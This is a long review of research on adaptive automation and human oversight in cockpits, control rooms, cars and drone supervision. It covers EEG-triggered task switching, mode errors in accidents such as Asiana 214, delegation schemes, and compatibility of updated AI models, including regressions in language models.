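To find out whether responding to the operator adds anything, experimenters need a comparison group whose members get just as many changes, but at moments unrelated to their own state. They usually use a yoked control, which pairs each person in the comparison group with someone in the adaptive group and replays the partner's changes. If the partner's system took over at 2 minutes 10 seconds, the yoked person's system does too, even if it is a bad moment for them.

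*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment at NASA's Langley Research Center that used this design. Thirty-six students, in three groups of 12, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting the high notes in a series of tones. The steering switched between manual and automatic.

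For the adaptive group, the computer calculated an index of engagement from the brain's electrical activity:

index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta).

Beta brain waves are faster and usually strengthen with engagement, while alpha and theta waves are slower and usually weaken. The computer updated the index every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of signal and compared it with the person's resting level.

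Each student did one 16-minute trial under each of two opposite rules. Under negative feedback, the computer took over the steering when engagement was above the resting level and gave it back when engagement fell below, which should keep people near a middle level. Under positive feedback, the computer did the reverse, so a student who was already disengaged also lost the steering. The yoked group received their partners' switches, and a third group received a similar number of switches at random times.

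The adaptive group steered best, with an average error of 8.55, compared with 11.06 for the yoked group and 10.45 for the random one. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and group membership accounted for about a sixth of the variation between people. The clearer finding is that the benefit was concentrated among adaptive students under negative feedback, who made smaller steering errors than students in any other combination of group and rule. They also scored 94 for counting tones, while every other combination scored between 83 and 87.

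Workload ratings differed much more. On the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored out of 100, the adaptive group averaged 63.7 and the other two groups about 88. The brain's response to the tones also suggested a lower workload. The P300, a part of this response that usually shrinks as people get busier, was about twice as large in the adaptive group under negative feedback as in any other condition.

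Switching alone doesn't easily explain these results. Negative feedback produced about 69 switches per trial and positive feedback about 51. If more switching were enough, the yoked and random groups should also have found the negative-feedback schedule easier, but their workload ratings didn't differ significantly. The adaptive students spent similar amounts of time in automatic and manual mode under both rules, so they didn't get more help under the better one.

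However, the experiment compared only well-timed switching with badly timed switching. No group steered by hand throughout or had a fixed division of work. Yoked students lost or regained the joystick about every 14 seconds for no apparent reason, which could easily have made the task harder than it would have been without switching. The adaptive group may therefore have done better partly because these switches disrupted everyone else.

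Bailey and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a similar brain-wave system and a fuller set of tasks. In the first of two experiments, the analysis covered 36 students, who each did three 15-minute trials. Only the steering switched, based on either the student's own brain waves or a partner's. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the main measures.

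| Measure | Own brain waves | Partner's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | 29.8 | 28.1 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 |
| Automation failures detected | 86.6% | 77.1% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68.1% | 60.7% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 |

The 24-point gap in workload from the earlier experiment had shrunk to less than five points. The students whose schedule was based on their own brain waves also did slightly worse at steering, the only task that the adaptation controlled.

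The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of timing. The difference in detected failures, for instance, was about 0.37 standard deviations, slightly more than Johnson's average for safety. If the true effect is 0.35, a comparison with 18 people in each group will reach statistical significance less than one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 128 people in each group.

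Small experiments can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With a dozen people per group, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so published successes tend to exaggerate the effect. This may partly explain the 2001 result. Brain-wave timing may also help more when steering is most of the job, as it was in 2001, than when it is one of several tasks. Bailey and colleagues suggest that their two groups may have prioritized the tasks slightly differently.

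The two kinds of experiment also use very different timescales. Parasuraman and colleagues returned a task once, for ten minutes, and the benefit lasted into the following blocks of automated flight. The exact timing of the return seems not to matter much for that purpose. Prinzel and colleagues moved a task back and forth several times a minute to hold a person's engagement steady. Timing does appear to matter there, although one good result and one inconclusive one are weak evidence.

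### Adaptive help compared with constant help

For a buyer, the practical alternative to adaptive automation is usually automation that stays on. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared the two in a simulated military reconnaissance mission. One person supervised a drone and a ground robot, identifying targets from the drone's pictures, steering the robot around obstacles and answering radio messages.

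The person also had to notice when a symbol on the map moved, which is harder when something else on the screen changes at the same moment. In an earlier experiment by Durlach on a similar military display, people detected 79% of position changes normally but only 37% when a distracting event, such as a window closing, coincided with them. A missed movement could mean a missed enemy unit, so the researchers used detection of these movements as a running check on the operator's awareness.

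One experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the person did everything by hand. In the second, software identified a drone's targets throughout. In the third, the adaptive condition, the same software came on only if the person's detection of map changes fell below a threshold. Both kinds of automation improved detection of changes and awareness of the situation, and lowered workload, compared with manual work. The adaptive version improved detection and lowered workload significantly more than the constant version did.

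The amount of help can't explain this advantage, because the adaptive condition never provided more automation than the constant one. People may stay more involved when they identify some of the targets themselves. But the experiment had no yoked or random group, so the same amount of help at arbitrary times might have worked as well. One of the measures of success also triggered the help, so the system was acting directly on part of what the researchers scored.

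Johnson describes two other studies with broadly similar findings. De Visser and Parasuraman found in 2011 that people working with robots reported less workload with adaptive help than with either constant help or none, and trusted the robots more by the end. In a 2004 study by Kaber and Endsley, the level of automation largely determined how much work the person and machine completed together, while periods of adaptive automation mainly improved a second task, in which people had to monitor for events. This suggests that how much the machine does affects the main output, and the timing of automation affects how much attention people have left for other tasks.

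The evidence on awareness is less encouraging. Researchers usually call it situation awareness, meaning noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In the reconnaissance experiment, awareness was better with automation than without, but the reported advantages of adaptive over constant help were in change detection and workload. Bailey and colleagues blanked the screen at the end of each trial and asked students for the last readings on several instruments. They found no overall difference in awareness between the adaptive and yoked groups.

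Some students' answers to a questionnaire suggested that they tend to trust automated devices too readily. When the switching followed a partner's schedule, these students recalled fewer readings than less trusting students did. That disadvantage disappeared when their own brain waves controlled the switching. This would be useful if it were confirmed, since overtrusting people are the most likely to miss a failure, but it is one significant result among many tests on a small sample. The recall test also measures practice to some extent. Average scores rose from 50% to 77% over the three trials, perhaps because students had learned what they would be asked.

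### From student volunteers to working crews

Most of these results come from students, and the benefit could be smaller or larger for professionals. Experienced controllers have routines for heavy traffic, so they may need less help, and those routines may also make an unexpected change in the division of work more disruptive. Vogl and colleagues report that the brain-wave trigger tested by Aricò and colleagues improved performance and reduced workload for student controllers in realistic air traffic control.

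Some direct evidence suggests that one effect carries over to pilots. Prinzel and colleagues cite work by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which a temporary return to manual control reduced missed failures among both pilots and non-pilots. The benefit lasted longer when the manual periods were repeated. These findings fit what airlines and regulators already believe about manual practice, and they make the 1996 result the most transferable of the experimental results described here.

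A bigger problem is that the experiments were short. The reconnaissance missions lasted about five minutes, the brain-wave trials 15 or 16 minutes each, and the sessions in the 1996 experiment 90 minutes altogether. A controller's shift lasts hours and a career lasts decades. A system that keeps someone alert for a quarter of an hour may become tiresome by the end of a shift, or people may learn to rely on it. Short experiments also can't detect a gradual loss of skill.

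Failures are also far more common in the laboratory than in real cockpits. Experimenters need enough of them to measure anything, so even the "reliable" automation in Bailey and colleagues' gauge task failed on one large drift in ten. Cockpit automation may work for months without a failure that the pilot has to catch. Since people miss more failures as failures become rarer, detection in service is likely to be worse than in these experiments. It is unknown whether ten minutes of manual control would still help when the next failure is a year away.

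According to Johnson, adaptive automation helped most in fast, high-risk jobs such as flying military drones, and least where demand was steady or a well-designed fixed system already worked well. Several studies found no gain in performance when workload was low, and a few participants reported boredom when the system left them little to do. A factory with a predictable production line therefore has less reason to adopt adaptive automation than an air traffic control centre with unpredictable peaks in workload.

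Finally, the switching in the brain-wave experiments would be hard to use in a real control room. Prinzel and colleagues' system changed the division of work about four times a minute, and in Bailey and colleagues' version the automatic periods lasted only ten seconds on average. The controllers who helped design CODA wanted five or six minutes' notice before a change of mode. A system can't give that much notice and still respond to a lapse of attention that lasts 20 seconds. Students steering a circle on a screen can tolerate sudden switches because they only have to pick up the joystick or let go of it. After each switch, a controller has to work out which tasks have moved and what state they are in.

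## How operators lose track of changing automation, and who should order the change

An operator who overlooks the sign that the system has changed mode carries on as if the old division of work still applied. They act, or wait, as the old mode required, and the result surprises them.

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds. A mode error happens when someone does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another, as Sarter and Woods (1993) explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. This can happen only if the person has lost track of the mode and the same action has different effects in different modes.

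In one airliner, pilots use the same small display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle. A setting of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as a setting of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is only about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who means to set the angle but is in vertical speed mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

Early cockpit automation had few modes and changed them only when the pilot told it to. A modern flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner from takeoff to landing, also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or is about to enter an unsafe condition. Pilots can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing when they wrongly believe the automation is still handling a task.

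Sarter and Woods trace an airliner crash at Bangalore partly to a change of this kind. When the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, selecting a lower one had a different effect. It put the system in OPEN DESCENT mode, which reduced the engines to idle and kept up speed by descending steeply. The pilot apparently did not know the aircraft was within that range. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

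### The crash of Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a sequence that began with the aircraft too high on its approach.

The pilot flying selected a different autopilot mode to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the system started to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle, which had been controlling the speed, into a mode called HOLD, where it does not control airspeed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and the observer in the cockpit all failed to notice the change.

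At 500 feet, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed. But it was slowing rapidly, the engines were still at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed only about 700. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

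The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abort. It also listed contributing factors, including fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described adequately. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report on the findings, the airline argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed even in HOLD. These explanations are compatible, because the crew should have watched their speed but also reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it.

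### What 20 airline pilots knew about their automation

One accident can't show how common such misunderstandings are. Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that tested their knowledge of the automation. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. In the debriefing, 15% of these pilots could correctly describe the settings, which shows that they had the knowledge but had not used it in time.

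Only four of the 20 pilots managed the automation entirely correctly during the aborted takeoff, and one of those four followed the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. In another event, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Fourteen believed in at least one method that would not have worked properly. Only five knew when the display would show that the go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing, was available.

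The researchers chose these events to expose weaknesses, so pilots would probably do better on an ordinary flight. But a misunderstanding is most dangerous in unusual and urgent situations. The simulator pilots had trouble identifying the current mode, understanding what the system does in it, and predicting what comes next. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, attributes mode problems to these three difficulties.

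### What adaptive switching adds

All these cases involved fixed automation. The autothrottle on the Asiana flight would have responded the same way to the same lever movement in the same mode on any other flight, regardless of the pilot's workload or state of mind. A pilot could have learned the rule from a complete manual.

Adaptive automation could make each of the three difficulties worse. If an estimate of workload triggers the changes, the operator can't see the estimate approaching the threshold, and two situations that look identical may lead to different divisions of work. The system also tends to make its changes when the operator is busy and least likely to notice them. Withdrawing the help later may be more dangerous than introducing it, because a task can then be left with nobody doing it.

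Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, gives an example from driving. A car is keeping itself in its lane, and its computer detects from the steering wheel that the driver has not been steering for a while. The computer hands the steering back to make the driver pay attention. If it does so without warning, the driver sees the edge of the lane approaching and expects the car to correct itself, but the car no longer will.

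A message would help, but its form matters. If the message only offers the driver control, a drowsy driver may not answer, and the car keeps steering. If it says the car will hand over control in a few seconds unless the driver objects, the same driver may get control without being ready for it. If it comes after the handover, even an alert driver may be taken by surprise.

There is little direct evidence on whether adaptive switching causes more mode errors than fixed automation does. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, accept that unpredictable switching might reduce an operator's situation awareness. They note that several simulation studies found the opposite, although it is unclear whether this would hold in practice.

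*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises related US Air Force experiments on supervising several drones. Participants assigned new targets to the drones and then changed the drones' routes. They finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A harder version of the experiment also favoured similar levels, and Ruff and Calhoun interpret the errors with mixed levels as mode errors. If so, a system that automates one task but not a closely related one could confuse people even if it chooses the right moment to do so.

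### The case for delegation

One way to avoid unexpected changes is to let only the operator order them. An operator who has just handed over a task knows when and why the change happened. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, changes are more predictable when the operator starts them than when the system does, but starting them adds to the operator's work.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that delegation can keep this extra work manageable. They compare it to a sports team's playbook. A captain can call a rehearsed play with a word or two because the players already know it. Similarly, an operator and a machine could share a list of tasks and subtasks, and the operator could give brief or detailed orders.

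Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, explains how this would work for a drone that has to photograph a target. The operator can order the whole mission and let the software choose an aircraft and a route. They can instead order only the flight to the target, or specify each point along the way. The operator also decides how much authority to hand over with each task. Miller distinguishes seven grades:

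| Authority | What the machine may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Plan and carry out the task without reporting |
| Inform | Plan and carry out the task, then report |
| Override | Proceed unless the person steps in |
| Approval | Plan the task, but wait for permission to carry it out |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan, while the person decides and chooses who carries it out |
| Monitor | Comment on the person's own plan and actions |
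| None | Nothing, because the person has not delegated the task |

The grade of automation can differ between tasks within one mission. An operator might give the software full authority over the route but accept only recommendations on how to photograph the target. This is much more flexible than an on-off switch and lets the operator save attention for the tasks that matter most.

There is some evidence that people value predictability for its own sake. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on software whose interface adapts to its user. Making the changes more predictable strongly increased satisfaction, while making them more accurate increased satisfaction and improved performance. A system that makes very good choices may therefore be worth some loss of predictability, at least when mistakes do little harm.

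A person can order a change without understanding it. The Asiana pilot, for example, personally selected the autopilot mode and moved the thrust levers. Some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would take the aircraft there. They were surprised when the aircraft did not respond, because a human colleague would have understood what they wanted. Delegation prevents surprises about who has a task, but people can still be wrong about how the machine will carry it out. Miller and Parasuraman's shared list of tasks is meant to address this, but it works only if the operator knows what each order includes.

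### When there is no time to ask

Delegation also takes time. According to Inagaki, an aircraft's collision avoidance system instructs pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and they should respond within five seconds. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact. Suppose two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 30 metres per second. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the rear car's cruise control can manage only 2.5, the gap disappears in about four seconds, and in that time the rear driver has to look up, understand the situation and brake.

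Inagaki therefore thinks that automation must sometimes act without the operator's consent. Some combat aircraft already have a system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes control if the pilot does not respond.

Inagaki argues mainly from a mathematical model of an engine failure during takeoff. The rule for the crew is to stop below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it, because a pilot who starts braking after V1 may run off the end of the runway.

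The model makes four assumptions:

- An alert sounds when a sensor detects an engine failure, but the alert may be false.
- The pilot may judge the alert correct, judge it false or hesitate, and either judgement may be wrong.
- A hesitating pilot follows one of two policies. A trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful one assumes that it is working.
- Wrong or late decisions have costs. The aircraft may take off when it should have stopped and need an emergency landing, it may stop unnecessarily, or it may overrun the runway.

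The expected loss after an alert, *L* = E[*Z* | alert], is the average of the loss *Z* over all the ways the situation could turn out. Inagaki compares this expected loss for the automated system (*A*), a distrustful pilot (*D*) and a trustful pilot (*T*), according to when the alert sounds.

| When the alert sounds | Expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | *D* ≤ *T* ≤ *A* | The pilot |
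| Near V1, but a pilot who does not hesitate can still stop in time | *D* ≤ *T*, and *A* may be higher or lower | It depends |
| Almost at V1, so only the automation can stop in time | *D* ≤ *T*, and *A* may be higher or lower | It depends |
| Almost at V1, and neither can stop in time | *A* ≤ *D* ≤ *T* | The automation |

An example with invented numbers shows how the order can reverse. Suppose 20% of alerts are false, an unnecessary stop counts as a loss of 1, and wrongly continuing counts as a loss of 5. Early in the takeoff, a system that stops at every alert has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A pilot who recognises half of the false alerts but also dismisses 1% of the true ones is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.14.

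Now suppose the alert sounds too late for anyone to stop before V1, and an overrun counts as a loss of 100. A system that always continues avoids this loss. A pilot who tries to stop in 2% of cases has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the automation is much better.

Inagaki concludes that no fixed division of authority is safest throughout the takeoff, and that authority has to move between the pilot and the automation as the situation changes. This follows from the model, but the model covers only one type of emergency. A real crew may have other reasons to stop or continue, and the automation may have faults besides a false engine alert.

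In the model, the pilot could also stay in charge if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting an engine failure, because the three losses then become equal in the last phase. Inagaki and two colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. The messages helped people decide correctly, but some participants with full authority still overran the runway. Nobody did when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff. Inagaki does not give the number of overruns, so the experiment supports the direction of the model's result but not its size.

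Accidents give some support to both sides. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew descended against their collision avoidance system's instruction to climb. Inagaki cites this as a case of a person with final authority making the wrong choice. Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that an air traffic controller had given the crew a conflicting instruction. They report that crews still sometimes follow a controller instead of the system, and that this is sometimes appropriate. A system that always overrode the crew would prevent some accidents but might cause others.

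The two positions are closer than they seem. Miller concedes that a person may be unable to override a machine in time, and that a late intervention might make the system unstable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would let automation start certain safety responses without permission, but they also want operators to be able to set conditions for automation before a mission. For example, a pilot could agree before takeoff that the computer will continue the takeoff after V1. The computer would then act without further approval, but the pilot would already know the rule. This works best for emergencies that people can describe in advance.

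### Experiments on adaptive and adaptable control

Ruff and Calhoun describe a direct comparison in the drone simulation. Participants analysed images from the drones and did several other tasks, including watching for changes on the display. In some trials, the level of automation for the image task depended on the participant's performance, while in others the participant could change it at any time.

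People detected changes slightly better when they controlled the automation themselves, perhaps because making the choice kept them involved. But they took slightly longer to analyse each image, which Ruff and Calhoun attribute to the work of managing the automation. Ruff and Calhoun give only the direction of these differences and no scores for workload or preference in this comparison, so it doesn't show which arrangement is better overall. It does suggest that there is a trade-off between predictability and workload, but that it may be modest in an ordinary task.

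In an earlier experiment, participants did prefer adaptive automation to a fixed level. They felt that it reduced their workload, and they performed better with it on the image task and on others. People evidently don't object to every change a machine makes, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would prefer to make the changes themselves.

How much time and attention operators spend managing automation depends on how they give orders. In another experiment, operators bent a line on a map to show a drone where to fly next. They typically specified a complex path in less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that this saved about 90% of the attention needed to fly the path by hand. Spending up to a minute on an order is reasonable during a long drone flight, but a control that slow would be useless during a takeoff.

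People also differ in the level of automation they choose when they have control. For the image task, highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, which acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants chose a level that waited for their consent. Colleagues doing the same job may therefore use adaptable automation very differently, which could cause confusion when one takes over from another.

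Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think delegation is promising but still needs to be tested under high workload and stress. This is the most important gap because, as Rouse points out, asking for help is itself a task.

### How to keep the operator informed

A clear display is the most obvious remedy. Sarter and Woods recommend showing the system's current mode, its goal and what could make it change. They also suggest sounds or vibrations for mode changes, since pilots' eyes are often busy, and a display of the system's recent and predicted behaviour. They had not tested these proposals, which they based on problems they had observed.

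Operators can misread a displayed mode if its name is ambiguous. Feary and Roth describe the crash of a Boeing 737 near Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter sent wrong data to the autothrottle, which provided too little power, and the aircraft stalled. The cockpit display used the same label for two autothrottle behaviours, and the one in effect was not the one the crew would have expected. A display for adaptive automation should therefore show which task has been reassigned and who or what now performs it, not just a general label such as "assist".

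The evidence is better for showing people what automation is doing and why, which researchers call transparency. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately. Letting them choose how much information to see did not improve accuracy further. Designers may therefore do better to choose a good fixed amount of information than to give operators another setting to manage.

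More information also takes more time to read. Miller (2014) points out in *Delegation and transparency* that automation can't save people mental work if they have to follow everything it does and why. Similarly, in Ruff and Calhoun's first drone experiment, participants took longer to plan routes at a high level of automation because they spent time checking the software's imperfect suggestions.

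Miller proposes basing what the system tells the operator on what the operator delegated. For example, someone who has ordered a drone to photograph a target before noon may need to hear only that the plan has changed or that the drone will be late. A full explanation can wait until the operator asks. This seems a sensible compromise, but the operator has to trust the system to recognise which departures from the plan are important.

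Advance notice gives people time to prepare, but they may come to depend on it. In an experiment Inagaki describes, 20 students drove a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. In trials 4 to 10, an alert told them when the car in front was braking too hard for the cruise control to cope. In trial 11, the car in front braked hard but no alert came, and the students were significantly late to respond. They had learned to wait for the alert instead of watching the car. Operators of an adaptive system that usually announces its changes could also respond late when an announcement fails.

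A veto gives the operator some control without requiring an order for every change. But the operator needs enough time to use it, as the controllers who tested CODA's five-second veto pointed out. Its safety also depends on what the system does if the operator doesn't respond. In computer simulations of a driver using cruise control, Inagaki and a colleague compared three responses to sudden braking ahead. The car either gave only a warning, gave a warning and then braked if the driver did not respond, or warned and braked at the same moment. The warning alone led to significantly more accidents than either of the other two responses.

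When a driver does not respond, the car can usually brake safely, but handing them the steering is risky because they may be asleep. Before a handover, the system should wait for a clear sign that the driver is ready, and stop the car safely if none comes. A single rule that lets the system make any change unless the driver vetoes it would be simpler to learn but less safe.

A system that asks for approval does not change silently, but people may approve bad suggestions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. When software recommended choices and was occasionally wrong, their decisions became much less accurate on those occasions. This did not happen when the software only provided information. Accuracy fell more when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Similarly,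 Bailey and colleagues' students missed more failures when the automation was more reliable. Approval is therefore a weak safeguard if the operator has no time or reason to examine the suggestion.

Making fewer changes would give operators less to track. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared automation that changed according to people's performance with automation that changed on a timetable. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, although the performance-based system made significantly more changes. The experiment had only 24 participants and could have missed a useful benefit, but, like the 1996 experiment with engine gauges, it supports trying a simple timetable first. Ruff and Calhoun's results on mixed levels also suggest changing closely related tasks together.

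Finally, training can teach people when and why the automation changes. In Sarter and Woods's study, pilots with more experience of the automation were better at applying what they knew about its modes. This suggests that practice helps, although more experienced pilots may differ in other ways. Sarter and Woods warn against just adding facts to a course, because some of their pilots did not use facts during the emergency that they could recite afterwards. They recommend practising with the automation in realistic situations, especially rare ones that a pilot might not meet for years.

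For an adaptive system, this practice should include badly timed changes, help that disappears and announcements that fail. It should also continue after the initial course, because training prepares operators only for the behaviour they practised, and retraining the system's model can change that behaviour.

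## How learning from use changes what people can expect

People who work with an automated adviser gradually learn which of its answers to accept and which to check. Retraining the system can make this knowledge wrong, even if the new version is better on average. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure the problem.

The workshop paper *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will soon return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. If the doctor keeps trusting the advice on those patients, decisions about them may get worse. This mistake resembles a mode error, because the doctor's habit was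 right for the old version.

The doctor will eventually notice the new errors, but people can be slow to revise their opinion of a system. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, their estimate did not change at all. Surprising results were more likely to change it. Some people may have changed their minds slightly but rounded to the same number, so the true share of trials in which beliefs stayed the same is probably lower.

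People's early impressions of a system can also last. *Rel-A.I* (2024) describes two earlier studies in which an overconfident system led people to rely on it wrongly in the long term, even if its stated confidence later matched its accuracy.

### Measuring what an update breaks

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a particular user if it introduces no errors in cases where that user trusts the system. A developer with thousands of users can't know what each of them trusts. The practical measure is therefore the compatibility score, which covers all the cases the old version got right:

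compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 850, but the new one fails on 60 cases that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

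Compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5%. This cannot be calculated from average accuracy alone, because with 800 and 850 successes, compatibility could be anywhere from 81.25% to 100%, depending on how many successes overlap.

This update helps a user who accepts every answer but harms one who relies on knowing exactly where the old version fails. The first user makes 200 errors with the old version and 150 with the new one. The second accepts the old version's 800 correct answers, works out the other 200 by hand and makes no errors. If the second user keeps the same habits after the update, they accept 60 wrong answers and gain nothing from the 110 new successes, because they still do those cases by hand.

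The score counts every lost success equally, although some matter much more than others. It also does not show whether the new errors form a pattern. If all 60 involve elderly patients, the doctor can learn to check elderly patients again, but there may be no rule to learn if the errors are scattered.

### The experiment with Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested whether incompatible updates harm real users by paying online workers to play an assembly-line game with an AI partner called Marvin. In each round, players saw an object, such as a blue square, and Marvin recommended whether to call it defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but this earned nothing.

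Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so players who accepted all its answers earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

The game lasted 150 rounds. After 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% in one of three ways:

- **Same boundary:** Marvin's errors stayed within the same type of object.
- **Compatible boundary:** Marvin made errors on only part of the old type, such as small blue squares.
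- **Incompatible boundary:** Marvin started making errors on objects it had previously judged correctly.

Compatible updates improved the team's score. After the incompatible update, teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had not changed, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate. Performance dropped while players learned the new pattern of errors and then stabilised.

The payments help explain why the drop outweighed the gain. A player who knew Marvin's errors perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. One extra wrong acceptance in every 80 objects would cancel that 0.2-cent increase. Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and the same update might have helped if the penalty had been lower. The correct answers were also random, so players could not use their own judgement to notice new errors,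 whereas a doctor could notice some without waiting for a bad result.

### Training a new version to keep old successes

Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always made the model better at telling the outcomes apart. But with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, the new model was right on only 72% of the cases the old one had got right for reoffending, 66% for loan default and 40% for death in hospital. These percentages may be lower than for a routine update, because the increase in training data was unusually large and a model trained on 200 examples may get some cases right by luck.

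The proposed remedy changes what the training process tries to minimise. Let *L* be the usual penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer on one training example. The new penalty is

*L* + *λD*,

where *D* equals *L* if the old model was right on that example and 0 if it was wrong. The total is therefore (1 + *λ*)*L* for old successes and *L* for everything else. With *λ* = 1, an error on an old success counts double.

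Developers choose *λ* according to how much accuracy they will give up for compatibility. In the tests, they could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy noticeably. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but the new model then tended to copy the old one's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

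### Language models that improve and regress

The problem also affects language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report how often the new version fails on samples that the old version got right. This rate is one minus compatibility.

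| Update | Task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths problems | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Hard multiple-choice questions | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Hard multiple-choice questions | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Short programs | +6.1 | 10.4% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder maths problems | +1.8 | 55.2% |

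The losses vary widely, even for the same update. The multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much ability the models lost, because the models had to answer without working through the question. Qwen2.5 was right on only about 42% of those questions, and some of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses. Even so, users will get wrong answers to some questions that the model used to answer correctly.

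Newer commercial models have the problem too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answered a search query. They kept the instructions the same and compared the grades with human ones. Newer versions were not consistently closer to the human grades.

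Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries, and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another, when the instructions asked for a grade directly. The same replacement improved agreement on both sets when the instructions first broke each query into smaller questions. A company that has tuned its instructions to one version of a model can't assume they will suit the next.

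Yu and colleagues report that this replacement, under the direct instructions, had a regression rate of 28.0% of the old model's correct grades. That can't be right, because the fall in agreement alone means the new model lost more than a third of them. The figure fits if it is a share of all grades, which would make compatibility only about 50%. By the same calculation, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only about 5% of the old model's correct grades. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost nearly 30%, although it raised agreement by more than half.

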